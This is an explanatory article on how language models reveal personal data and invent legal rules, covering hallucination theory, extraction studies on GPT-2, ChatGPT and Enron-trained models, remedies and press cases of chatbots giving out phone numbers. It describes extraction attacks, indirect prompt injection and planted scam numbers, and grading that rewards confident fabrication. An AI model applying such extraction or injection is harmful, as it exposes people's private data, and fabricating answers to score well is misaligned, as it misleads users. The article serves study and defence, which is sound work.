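# Leaked personal data and invented regulatory claims in the output of generative AI

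## How language models come to reveal personal data and invent regulatory claims

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do many search assistants, customer-service agents and tools for drafting or reviewing documents. Their replies can disclose personal data, such as the mobile number of somebody who never published it, or make false regulatory claims, for instance that a law forbids something it permits. Both faults matter especially to people who handle personal information or answer to a regulator, and both result from the same process of predicting text.

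### How a model writes a reply

Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, can reach a model as four tokens, D/EEP/SEE/K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

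The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context, which changes with every request, consists of the user's question, the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, stored memories, and any documents or search results that the software has fetched.

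OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that training text has no true/false labels. The model gets examples of fluent writing and has to approximate their overall distribution. Training text doesn't label private data either, so a phone number from a stolen customer file looks like one from a press release. Developers filter training text and train models to refuse some requests for private information, but this makes models tend to refuse certain kinds of question without labelling each fact. Text in the model's context also lacks built-in labels. A developer can write "confidential" above a document, but the model receives that word as more text. It makes some continuations less likely, and the document is still as easy to copy as before.

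### What counts as personal data

Americans usually call personal data "personally identifiable information" (PII). The most common official definition in *PII*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information linked to that person. *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models*, a 2025 research survey, separates direct identifiers, such as an email address or social security number, from quasi-identifiers, such as a name, birth date or postcode, which may identify someone only when combined.

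European law uses the broader term "personal data". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 4 Definitions*, defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A note that a certain tenant pays the rent late is personal data, even though a search for phone numbers and account numbers would miss it. The definition seems likely to survive the current reform of EU digital law. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep it.

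### How personal data reaches a reply

Some of the personal data that language models reveal is stored in their weights. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026), a Stanford policy brief, King and Saade argue that developers scrape so much text that it inevitably includes personal data unless they remove it. Researchers have found US social security numbers in some training sets. A model can memorise such text and later reproduce it word for word. King and Saade add that this may be more likely for uncommon strings and for text from late in training. An organisation's own records may therefore be at greater risk, because fine-tuning, which adapts a model to those records, comes last. A model can reveal a memorised detail when a prompt repeats the text that surrounded it, or sometimes when the prompt only names the person. Researchers have extracted memorised text from both commercial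 chatbots and experimental models.

The context is a more direct source of personal data. When an assistant has a client's file in its context, the model can copy from the file without having memorised it. Many chatbots now also keep a memory of earlier conversations, so a remark about an illness may be in the context months later when the user asks for help with a cover letter. Outsiders can exploit the context through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page or document. The model processes these instructions as if they were legitimate, and King and Saade describe how this can make an application send out material from private files.

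Assistants with a search tool can reveal personal data from the live web, because the pages the tool fetches are added to the context like any other document. Retraining the model would not prevent this while the page stays online, so the person concerned has to seek removal from the website or the search index.

A reply can also contain personal data that does not appear in any source. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in ordinary text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security and privacy study, lists this result separately from the recovery of memorised text. King and Saade extend the concern to sexual orientation, political views and the real names behind pseudonymous posts. Deleting a sentence from the training data does little to prevent such inferences, because the inferred fact was never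 written there.

Finally, a model can make up a detail that happens to match a real person. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. OpenAI points out that a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. With enough users, some guesses will be. Invented phone numbers are worse in one respect, because a number in a valid format may belong to a stranger who has nothing to do with the question.

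It is seldom possible to tell from the reply which of these things happened. This is a difficulty for researchers because, as *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models* reports, only a relatively small fraction of the PII that turns up in training-data attacks is genuine. Many researchers therefore use the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages from a collapsed energy company, where they can look up whether an address or phone number is genuine.

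The service around a model can also leak data, for example through an open storage folder or a tracking script. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chat platforms and found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' prompts verbatim. Checking the model's replies cannot stop such leaks, because the data leaves through the web page.

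### Invented rules and invented violations

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the sources given to the model do not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts a source from output that adds something the source does not contain, which may even be true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, then adds a date for the manuscript that is missing from the reference text. An AI legal assistant with a regulation in its context can make either error, by misstating a duty or by adding one from somewhere else.

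People use "hallucinated compliance violation" for two different errors. In the first, the model invents a rule. For example, a chatbot might tell a shop owner that Article 104 of the GDPR obliges her to delete customers' emails after 30 days, although the GDPR ends at Article 99. In the second, the model invents a violation of a real rule. A chatbot might tell a patient that a regulator fined her dentist for publishing medical records, which is illegal, when no such fine exists. A lawyer can check the shop owner's claim against the text of the regulation. Checking the patient's claim requires facts about the dentist, and there may be no public record that proves a fine never happened.

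### Why the inventions arise

A common guess is that models repeat errors from the web. They do, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make a test, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

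error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the passing statements and their share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where every correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. When both terms are small, the model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges statements in the test.

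Pretrained models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but they cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the paper derives a simpler bound that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes an idealised setting in which the answers are random and independent of one another, so the bound is a guide to where errors will occur rather than a forecast for any product.

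Kalai and colleagues' reasoning about birthdays carries over to law fairly well. Legal text is heavily patterned. A phrase like "Under Article 17(3)(b), the controller shall" follows a form that appears in countless documents, so a model can learn it as it learns spelling. The article number of a particular duty is much more like a birthday, since nothing in a duty to keep records determines that it should be in Article 30. Famous provisions are repeated often enough for a model to learn their numbers anyway. A municipal by-law or a regulator's guidance note may appear once in the training data or not at all, so one would expect the model to get the form right and the content wrong. A specific citation also looks like a good answer, because readers take an article number as a sign that somebody looked it up.

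Research on the internal workings of models suggests a reason they do not decline to answer in such cases. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes a circuit in Claude that makes it decline by default, and features that switch this circuit off when the question is about something familiar. The mechanism misfires when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested detail. If it works the same way for laws as for people, obscure questions about a well-known law such as the GDPR carry a particular risk of invented answers.

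Later training considerably reduces these errors, but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. Under the usual grading, a model with a 30% chance of citing the right article would average 0.3 points by citing and zero by abstaining, so citing always gives it the better expected score. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, citing would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, and abstaining would score higher unless the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

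OpenAI gives a striking comparison from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same four researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on four models from late 2025. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Both errors and accuracy fell in every model, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard has a reason to leave the remedy out. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a test can reward a model for abstaining when the stakes are high.

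It is less certain how much of the problem the grading explains. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and its newer model shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower accuracy score for far fewer errors. Developers also often train models on people's ratings of replies, which can reward fabrication as the benchmarks do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance.

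Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it only looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums, and otherwise output "I don't know". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which on a plain reading includes an abstention. Someone asking about the law may find an abstention inconvenient but could lose money by relying on a false rule.

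### Checking for disclosure and checking for truth

Leaks and inventions need different checks, because a leak does harm by giving true information to somebody who should not have it, whereas an invention does harm when somebody believes a false statement. Response scoring checks for truth by rating how likely a claim is to be true or supported. A leaked home address would pass this check, and better evidence for the address would make it more likely to pass. Redaction checks for disclosure by finding and masking personal data, so it would miss "Article 104 of the GDPR", which contains none. The false story about the dentist calls for both checks, since a filter may mask his name without detecting that the story is false.

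Two measures describe how well any such check works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that get flagged. If 50 of 1,000 replies contain personal data and a filter flags 60 replies, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 67% (40 of 60) and its recall is 80% (40 of 50). Ten leaks reach the user, and the filter blocks 20 replies that contain no personal data. A vendor can make either measure look good at the expense of the other. A filter that flagged all 1,000 replies would have 100% recall but only 5% precision, while one that flagged a single obvious leak would have 100% precision but miss the other 49.

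## Personal data recovered from training sets

Researchers have tried for years to extract memorised personal data from language models, mostly email addresses, phone numbers and names. They still disagree about how much of the personal data that models output was ever stored in the weights. The first experiments aimed only to show that extraction from a large model was possible.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

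Many people doubted that large language models memorised their training text, because these models hardly overfit. A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than new text of the same kind, and a wide gap usually means that it has memorised examples. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, had only about 10% less error on its training text than on new text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that this average was misleading, because a model can predict most of its training text no better than new text and still store a few passages word for word.

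Researchers had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and looked for passages to which it gave an unusually high probability. Any language model gives ordinary fluent sentences a high probability, so they compared GPT-2's probabilities with those of a reference model. If GPT-2 rates a string of digits as likely and another model rates it as very unlikely, the string was probably in GPT-2's training data. The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. With the help of GPT-2's creators, they confirmed that over 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text, including 67 of the 100 from the best combination. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

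Some of the passages came from a single training document, though one document can repeat a string many times. All of the passages were already public, and the person with the fax number had posted those details as the contact for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still counted this as a privacy problem, because a chatbot could output the same details in response to an unrelated question. They also concluded that larger models were more vulnerable, and that memorised text could appear without any attacker, since they had found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

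The GPT-2 attack recovered only about 0.00001% of the training set. Yet when other researchers prompted models with the openings of training passages, the models correctly completed roughly 1% of them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the GPT-2 attack had extracted little training data or more than the researchers could verify. They repeated the attack on nine open models with public training sets, generated a billion tokens from each, and automatically searched the training data for the output. They required a match to have at least 50 identical tokens in a row. They chose that length after comparing the training data with later news articles and finding no overlap longer than 25 tokens except direct quotations.

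Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of distinct memorised 50-token strings. Most of the earlier gap therefore arose because checking by hand took so much work.

ChatGPT at first looked much safer because the model behind it, gpt-3.5-turbo, output almost no memorised text under the same attack. The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce raw web-like text, and its rate of memorised output rose 150-fold. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers merged several public collections into nine terabytes of web text and searched that instead. They recovered more than 10,000 training passages for $200 in usage fees and estimated that a bigger budget would yield more than ten times as many.

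The researchers concluded that training a model to behave as a helpful assistant does not remove what it has memorised. Their specific attack is now of historical interest. It worked on no other production model they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to address it before publishing. The 10,000 passages were training text of all kinds, so we cannot tell from that figure how many people's details they included.

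### Real addresses and invented ones

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) used the Enron emails to separate real contact details from invented ones in the output of seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes those emails. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original emails and the Pile's version of them, and counted a detail in a model's output as verified only if it was on the list.

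The models had between 70 million and six billion parameters, or weights. The researchers used three styles of prompt. The first was generic and contained nothing from any real email, the second was a sentence leading up to a contact detail, and the third consisted of the opening words of real training emails. They ran each style three times on each model with 5,000 prompts per run, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

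With generic prompts, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, produced an average of 374 distinct real email addresses per run over three runs. Most of the addresses it produced were invented. The real ones made up 7.5% of the 4,963 strings it produced in the format of an email address.

The proportion of real data was far lower in a setting that the researchers copied from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues. There, the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote 1,632 address-like strings per run, of which 27 were real, and 939 phone-like numbers, of which 15 were real. Counting by format alone would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold in both cases. Zeng and colleagues had reported 245 addresses from the same model with the same number of prompts.

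Larger models leaked far more real addresses. Four of the models, the Pythia family, differ only in size. Under generic prompts, the number of real addresses they produced per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6, 88 and then 263 at 1.4 billion. The fourth model is about nine times the size of the second but leaked about forty times as many addresses. The share of address-like strings that were real also rose, from 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model to 4.1% for the largest.

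An attacker who knew real training text extracted only slightly more real email addresses from GPT-J-6B (413 instead of 374), but more than twice as many phone numbers (180 instead of 76).

Repetition mattered most of all. Makhlouf and colleagues sorted the addresses on their list by how often each occurs in the training data and checked which ones had come out in at least one of the 63 runs:

| Occurrences in training data | Addresses on the list | Recovered | Share |
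|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address in an email signature can easily appear more than 50 times, since every reply copies it. The most repeated fifth of the addresses accounted for 83% of those recovered. The recovery rate for phone numbers also rose with repetition, from 1.4% for numbers that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur 46 times or more.

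Carlini and colleagues recovered strings from GPT-2 that appeared in only one training document, including long identifiers that are effectively random. Such strings are a special risk because a model cannot work them out from other text and can predict them only by storing them. But the figures above suggest that a single occurrence is seldom enough for that, at least in models of this size.

### Repeated queries and fine-tuning

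An attacker who wants one person's details can query a model repeatedly. Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps in *PII-Scope*, again with GPT-J-6B and the Enron emails. The 3,333 people in the usual test set share only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common domains cover almost 45% of them. An attacker who knows someone's domain can often guess the rest of the address, so the researchers kept only one person per domain. They set some of these people aside as the attacker's prior knowledge and tested the remaining 308.

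When the attacker knew only the person's name, a single query recovered at best 2.6% of the addresses. Using 256 queries, with varied prompts and different sampled answers, recovered 14.0%. The study is known for this fivefold increase; other attack methods improved by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. An address counted as recovered if it appeared at least once among all the answers, so the attacker would still have to work out which answer was correct. Attackers who fed recovered addresses into later attempts roughly doubled their success over ten rounds.

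Nakka and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails themselves and repeated the 256 queries:

| What the attacker knows | Emails, original model | Emails, fine-tuned | Phones, original model | Phones, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 14.0% | 58.1% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| The training text before the detail | 39.0% | 73.1% | 11.7% | 62.3% |

Fine-tuning raised every figure steeply, which supports the warning that an organisation's own records are at greater risk than text from early in training. A person's name often reveals half of their email address but never their phone number, so some of the 14% in the first row may be correct guesses. This could explain part of the gap between emails and phone numbers in that row.

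### Memory or guesswork

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guessing explains most of the leakage that researchers have reported. They took three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters and collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the models' public training data. For each attempt at extraction they measured how much of the answer the prompt had already given away. The score is the longest run of characters that the prompt p shares with the target s, divided by the length of the target:

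c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

For an email address, the researchers score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, then average the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt contains only the name Maria Jensen and the target is maria.jensen@example.com. Without the punctuation and the ".com", the first part has 11 letters, all of which appear in the prompt in the right order. The domain has seven letters, and its longest run in common with the name is one letter. The score is (11 + 1) / 18, or 0.67, which means the prompt already contained about two thirds of the answer. The researchers accept a recovery as evidence of memorization only if the score is low.

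Few recoveries passed this test. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in the training data, the largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08% of attempts) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). Prompts had an average score of 0.90 when the model got the email address right and 0.50 when it got it wrong, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a score below 0.5, the success rate for email fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers differed by a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. Prompts built around a name recovered about 0.06% of email addresses, and roughly 80% of these were Gmail addresses that closely followed the name.

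The paper's best evidence comes from 16,826 examples containing addresses that were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as it completed the training examples. It cannot have memorised addresses it was never trained on, so its success with the training examples does not require memorisation either.

Luo and colleagues also made generic requests without names, as Makhlouf and colleagues had, and generated 20,000 outputs per language for each type of data. About 0.3% of the details the largest model produced were real. The researchers call this share negligible, and some of the email addresses were "info@" addresses that belong to no particular person. The count looks less negligible, since it includes 2,074 real phone numbers. The researchers also tried eight statistical tests meant to detect whether a passage was in the training data.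 On passages containing email addresses, the tests did little better than chance.

The objection is strongest against experiments that supply a name, such as those in *PII-Scope*. It is weaker against the 374 Enron addresses, because those prompts contained no names, though Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-J-6B could have recalled an employee's name and built the address from the company's usual pattern. Their phone numbers are harder to explain this way. Random digits would match a number that occurs once in the training data about as often as one that occurs 50 times, yet the models recovered the most repeated numbers almost 19 times as often as those that occur once. The 1.4% recovery rate for numbers that occur once may be partly luck, but the steep increase with repetition suggests memorization.

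Luo and colleagues also ran their own test of GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails. The model completed 333 addresses, with an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for its failures. This gap is much narrower than in their multilingual models, so clues in the prompt explain less of the difference here. They did not sort their data by how often items were repeated. If most of their addresses occur only a few times in the training data, a success rate near zero is roughly what one would expect from the Enron table.

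Private records offer a cleaner test, because a model that has not yet trained on them can only guess what they contain. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital. They fine-tuned models to write each patient's follow-up plan. People's names appear in the input for this task, but the model has no reason to output them. The researchers then gave the model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and recorded whether it completed the name.

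Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and about 46 afterward, averaged over several training runs. However, the number of distinct names barely changed, from 15 to 14. Two larger models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, completed fewer names correctly after fine-tuning than before. Llama 3.2 1B assigned higher probabilities to the true names after training on the records, so it had learned something about them. These results are far from the 58% in *PII-Scope*, probably because Nakka and colleagues trained their model to write the emails themselves, including the addresses.

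In the hospital data, the number of times a name was repeated explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that a model stores what is useful for its task, and headers are not useful for planning follow-up appointments.

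Makhlouf and colleagues have shown that open models can reveal real people's contact details even when the prompt contains none, mainly details repeated dozens of times in the training data. Luo and colleagues have shown that a correct completion is weak evidence of memorization when the prompt contains most of the answer. Neither group tested a current commercial chatbot. Such chatbots have given out real people's phone numbers, but we cannot tell from these experiments how often that happens or whether the numbers came from training data.

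The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the model memorized the personal data or inferred it, though the difference may not matter to the person whose data is exposed. After a developer deletes an address from the training data, the model can still infer it from the person's name.

### Remedies in the training data

Because repetition makes details much easier to extract, the obvious remedy is deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues recommended it in 2020 but warned that it could not prevent every attack. Nasr and colleagues tested two Pythia models in versions trained on the ordinary Pile and on a deduplicated one. The deduplicated versions output slightly more memorised text: 0.58% against 0.45% for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 0.60% against 0.55% for the one with 6.9 billion.

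This is a single comparison, and it covers all text, not only personal data. The result may have been disappointing because developers usually remove duplicate documents, and 50 different emails with the same signature are not duplicates. OpenAI had also deduplicated GPT-2's training pages this way.

In scrubbing, a program searches the training text for names, addresses and numbers and masks them. Lukas, Salem and colleagues found in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) that scrubbing reduces leakage but does not prevent it. The program misses some items, and setting it to mask more makes the text less useful.

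Nakka and colleagues compared two copies of Meta's LLaMA-7B, one fine-tuned on the raw Enron emails and the other on a scrubbed version. An attacker with the name and 256 queries recovered 30.2% of addresses from the first copy and 17.2% from the second. With the text that preceded the address in the training data, the attacker recovered 60.4% and 34.4%. Scrubbing cut recovery by nearly half. Some of the addresses still recovered may have been guessed, which scrubbing cannot prevent.

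### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how far any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record. For a training procedure M and any set S of possible results, the guarantee is that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

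The numbers ε and δ set the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Szep and colleagues mostly used ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001. Suppose that without Maria Jensen's record, the chance of getting a model that would reveal her phone number in answer to a certain prompt is one in a billion. Including her record can multiply that chance by at most e^6, which is about 403, and then add at most δ. The chance is then at most about one in 96,000, so an attacker would learn very little by trying.

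The guarantee is weak for repeated data because it covers only one record at a time. If someone's number occurs in 50 records, the guarantee for all of them together has an ε of 300 instead of 6, and e^300 is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. The most repeated details, which leak most, therefore get the least protection, unless the developer treats everything about one person as a single record. That is difficult with scraped web text because nobody has marked which passages are about whom. Lukas and colleagues applied the guarantee to single sentences and still recovered about 3% of the personal data.

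Differential privacy also reduces output quality and lengthens training. In the hospital experiment, it reduced the number of correctly completed names from about 46 to 27, while the score for the follow-up plans fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. On a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, the task score fell from 0.86 to 0.55. Szep and colleagues stress that even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only around 40%. But Llama 3.2 1B had completed 25 names before it trained on any of the records, so the 27 that remained were close to the level of guesswork, and there may have been little memorisation left to remove.

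### Unlearning

Developers can also try unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights so that it assigns a low probability to chosen items. This avoids retraining from scratch but requires a list of the items to suppress. Szep and colleagues trained models to suppress some of the names in the hospital records, then tested whether the effect extended to other names. In Llama 3.2 1B it partly did, with correct completions falling from 46 to about 29. In a model with 8 billion parameters it did not, and the count went from 48 to 51.

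Two related methods had opposite effects. In the first, the researchers showed the model pairs of texts and trained it to prefer the version with the personal data masked. This reduced the larger model's correct names from 48 to three, the best result in the study, with a modest loss in task performance. In the second, they added a penalty on names during fine-tuning itself, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 6,841 names, compared with 91 in an ordinary run.

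A low count after such training does not prove that the data is gone. Nakka and colleagues cite work by Patil and colleagues, who recovered supposedly erased private data from a model's internal layers, and by Łucki and colleagues, who restored unlearned abilities with a little fine-tuning. Similarly, gpt-3.5-turbo seemed to have memorised almost nothing until somebody found the right kind of prompt in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT.

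Controls on the output therefore have to handle some of the risk. A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it or scrub its training data. None of these remedies removes personal data that enters through the context or a web search, and none stops the model from guessing personal data correctly. A redaction model such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter can mask a phone number in a reply whatever its origin. But it cannot distinguish the 27 real addresses from the rest of the 1,632 that GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote using the text alone, so a company that wants to stop the real ones has to mask the invented ones too.

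## Chatbots that gave out real people's phone numbers

Most of the evidence about commercial chatbots comes from people who began to get calls meant for somebody else. Eileen Guo reported several cases in MIT Technology Review in May 2026. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes an Israeli software developer who got customer-service calls because Google's chatbot, Gemini, was giving out his number. A researcher at the University of Washington obtained a colleague's number from a chatbot. A Reddit user described weeks of calls from strangers, though that account has not been independently confirmed.

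The colleague's number was correct. In the other two cases, the chatbot apparently attached a private number to businesses unrelated to the number's owner.

### Private numbers given for businesses

*AI gave me your number* (Cuthbertson, 2026) quotes a post by a Reddit user whose callers wanted a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. According to the post, every caller had got the user's number from "Google's AI".

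A Spanish case is better documented. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a 39-year-old engineer, Fernando, who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who demanded a refund for a late order from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash or an update on a mango order in Toledo. When Fernando could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number as a restaurant's to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

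Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), AI safety researcher Linda Petrini finds it plausible that the chatbots retrieve it from web pages linking it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models may generate it without any such record. Models do not choose digits evenly, so they produce some sequences much more often than others. Google also blamed a possible hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), and an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

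The range of businesses supports Hernández-Orallo's view, because a previous owner of the number would probably have worked in one trade, not in pharmacy, car washing and catering at once. The models in the Enron experiments also reproduced mainly numbers that occurred dozens of times in their training data, and a number that common would probably turn up in a search engine. The ChatGPT reply is evidence against his view. At most 200 million numbers have the format of a Spanish mobile number, so two companies' models would almost never produce the same one at random. They might do so if similar training text had given them the same bias, or if both had been trained on pages that have since gone offline. A sample number in a website template, which many small firms forgot to replace, would fit most of the facts, but there is no evidence of one so far.

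The Reddit user's callers also wanted unrelated trades, so the same explanation may apply. The developer's case is harder to judge. If Gemini gave his number for only one company, the simplest explanation is that it misread a web page. Invention becomes more likely if it gave the number for several.

In all three cases the calls kept coming, so a number that a chatbot invented once cannot explain them. Newspapers would seldom hear about such one-off inventions, because each leads to a single puzzling call that the recipient takes for a misdial. We therefore cannot tell from the press reports how common they are.

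A chatbot can also give a wrong number without inventing it. Cuthbertson describes research by the AI security firm Aurascape on scammers who plant fake helpline numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube comments. The scammers place the numbers next to phrases that people are likely to ask about, so that AI crawlers pick them up. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search AI were directing customers of airlines, travel platforms and banks to fake call centres. Those numbers belong to the scammers, but a private number on a badly laid-out page could get into a reply in the same way.

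### Telling the explanations apart

A simple way to test where the number came from is to ask the same question many times with web search switched off. If the number disappears, it probably came from a page the chatbot fetched. If it persists, the model either memorised it or tends to produce it as a guess. Asking for the phone numbers of businesses that do not exist would help distinguish memorisation from guessing. No training text links Fernando's number to an imaginary bakery, so if the model gave it for one, it would be using the number as a stock answer, though it might have learned that answer from a real page. Somebody would have to run these tests soon, because companies replace their models every few months.

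Google and OpenAI could presumably settle part of the question from their logs, which should record whether the chatbot ran a search and what it found. Neither company seems to have published those logs for any of these cases.

Researchers can trace data more reliably if they mark it before it spreads. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about fictitious people and companies. Each site gave every visiting scraper, a program that copies web pages, its own version of ten details. One scraper might be shown that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later the researchers asked chatbots about Alice. A reply that mentioned Los Angeles pointed to the second scraper, but they discarded matches on a single detail because a chatbot could produce one by chance. The method found links between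 scrapers and chatbots across 18 commercial products, including some links the companies had not disclosed. It cannot show where Fernando's number came from, because nobody marked the number before it spread.

### Correct numbers for named people

A chatbot is very unlikely to guess a named person's phone number correctly, which leaves memorised text and live search as explanations for the colleague's number in Washington. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether the number was on a web page at the time and whether the chatbot cited that page. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a May news item from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on using chatbots to find personal information. The three do not appear to have published results yet.

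Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, tested five chatbots by asking about himself. ChatGPT gave a phone number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, and then his old address. Both appeared in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. A model would be unlikely to memorise a number from one obscure document, so the best explanation is that ChatGPT found it through live search. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one for a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles.

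Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give his phone number, even when he told Grok that it was a matter of life and death. Perplexity did supply his username on the messaging app Signal.

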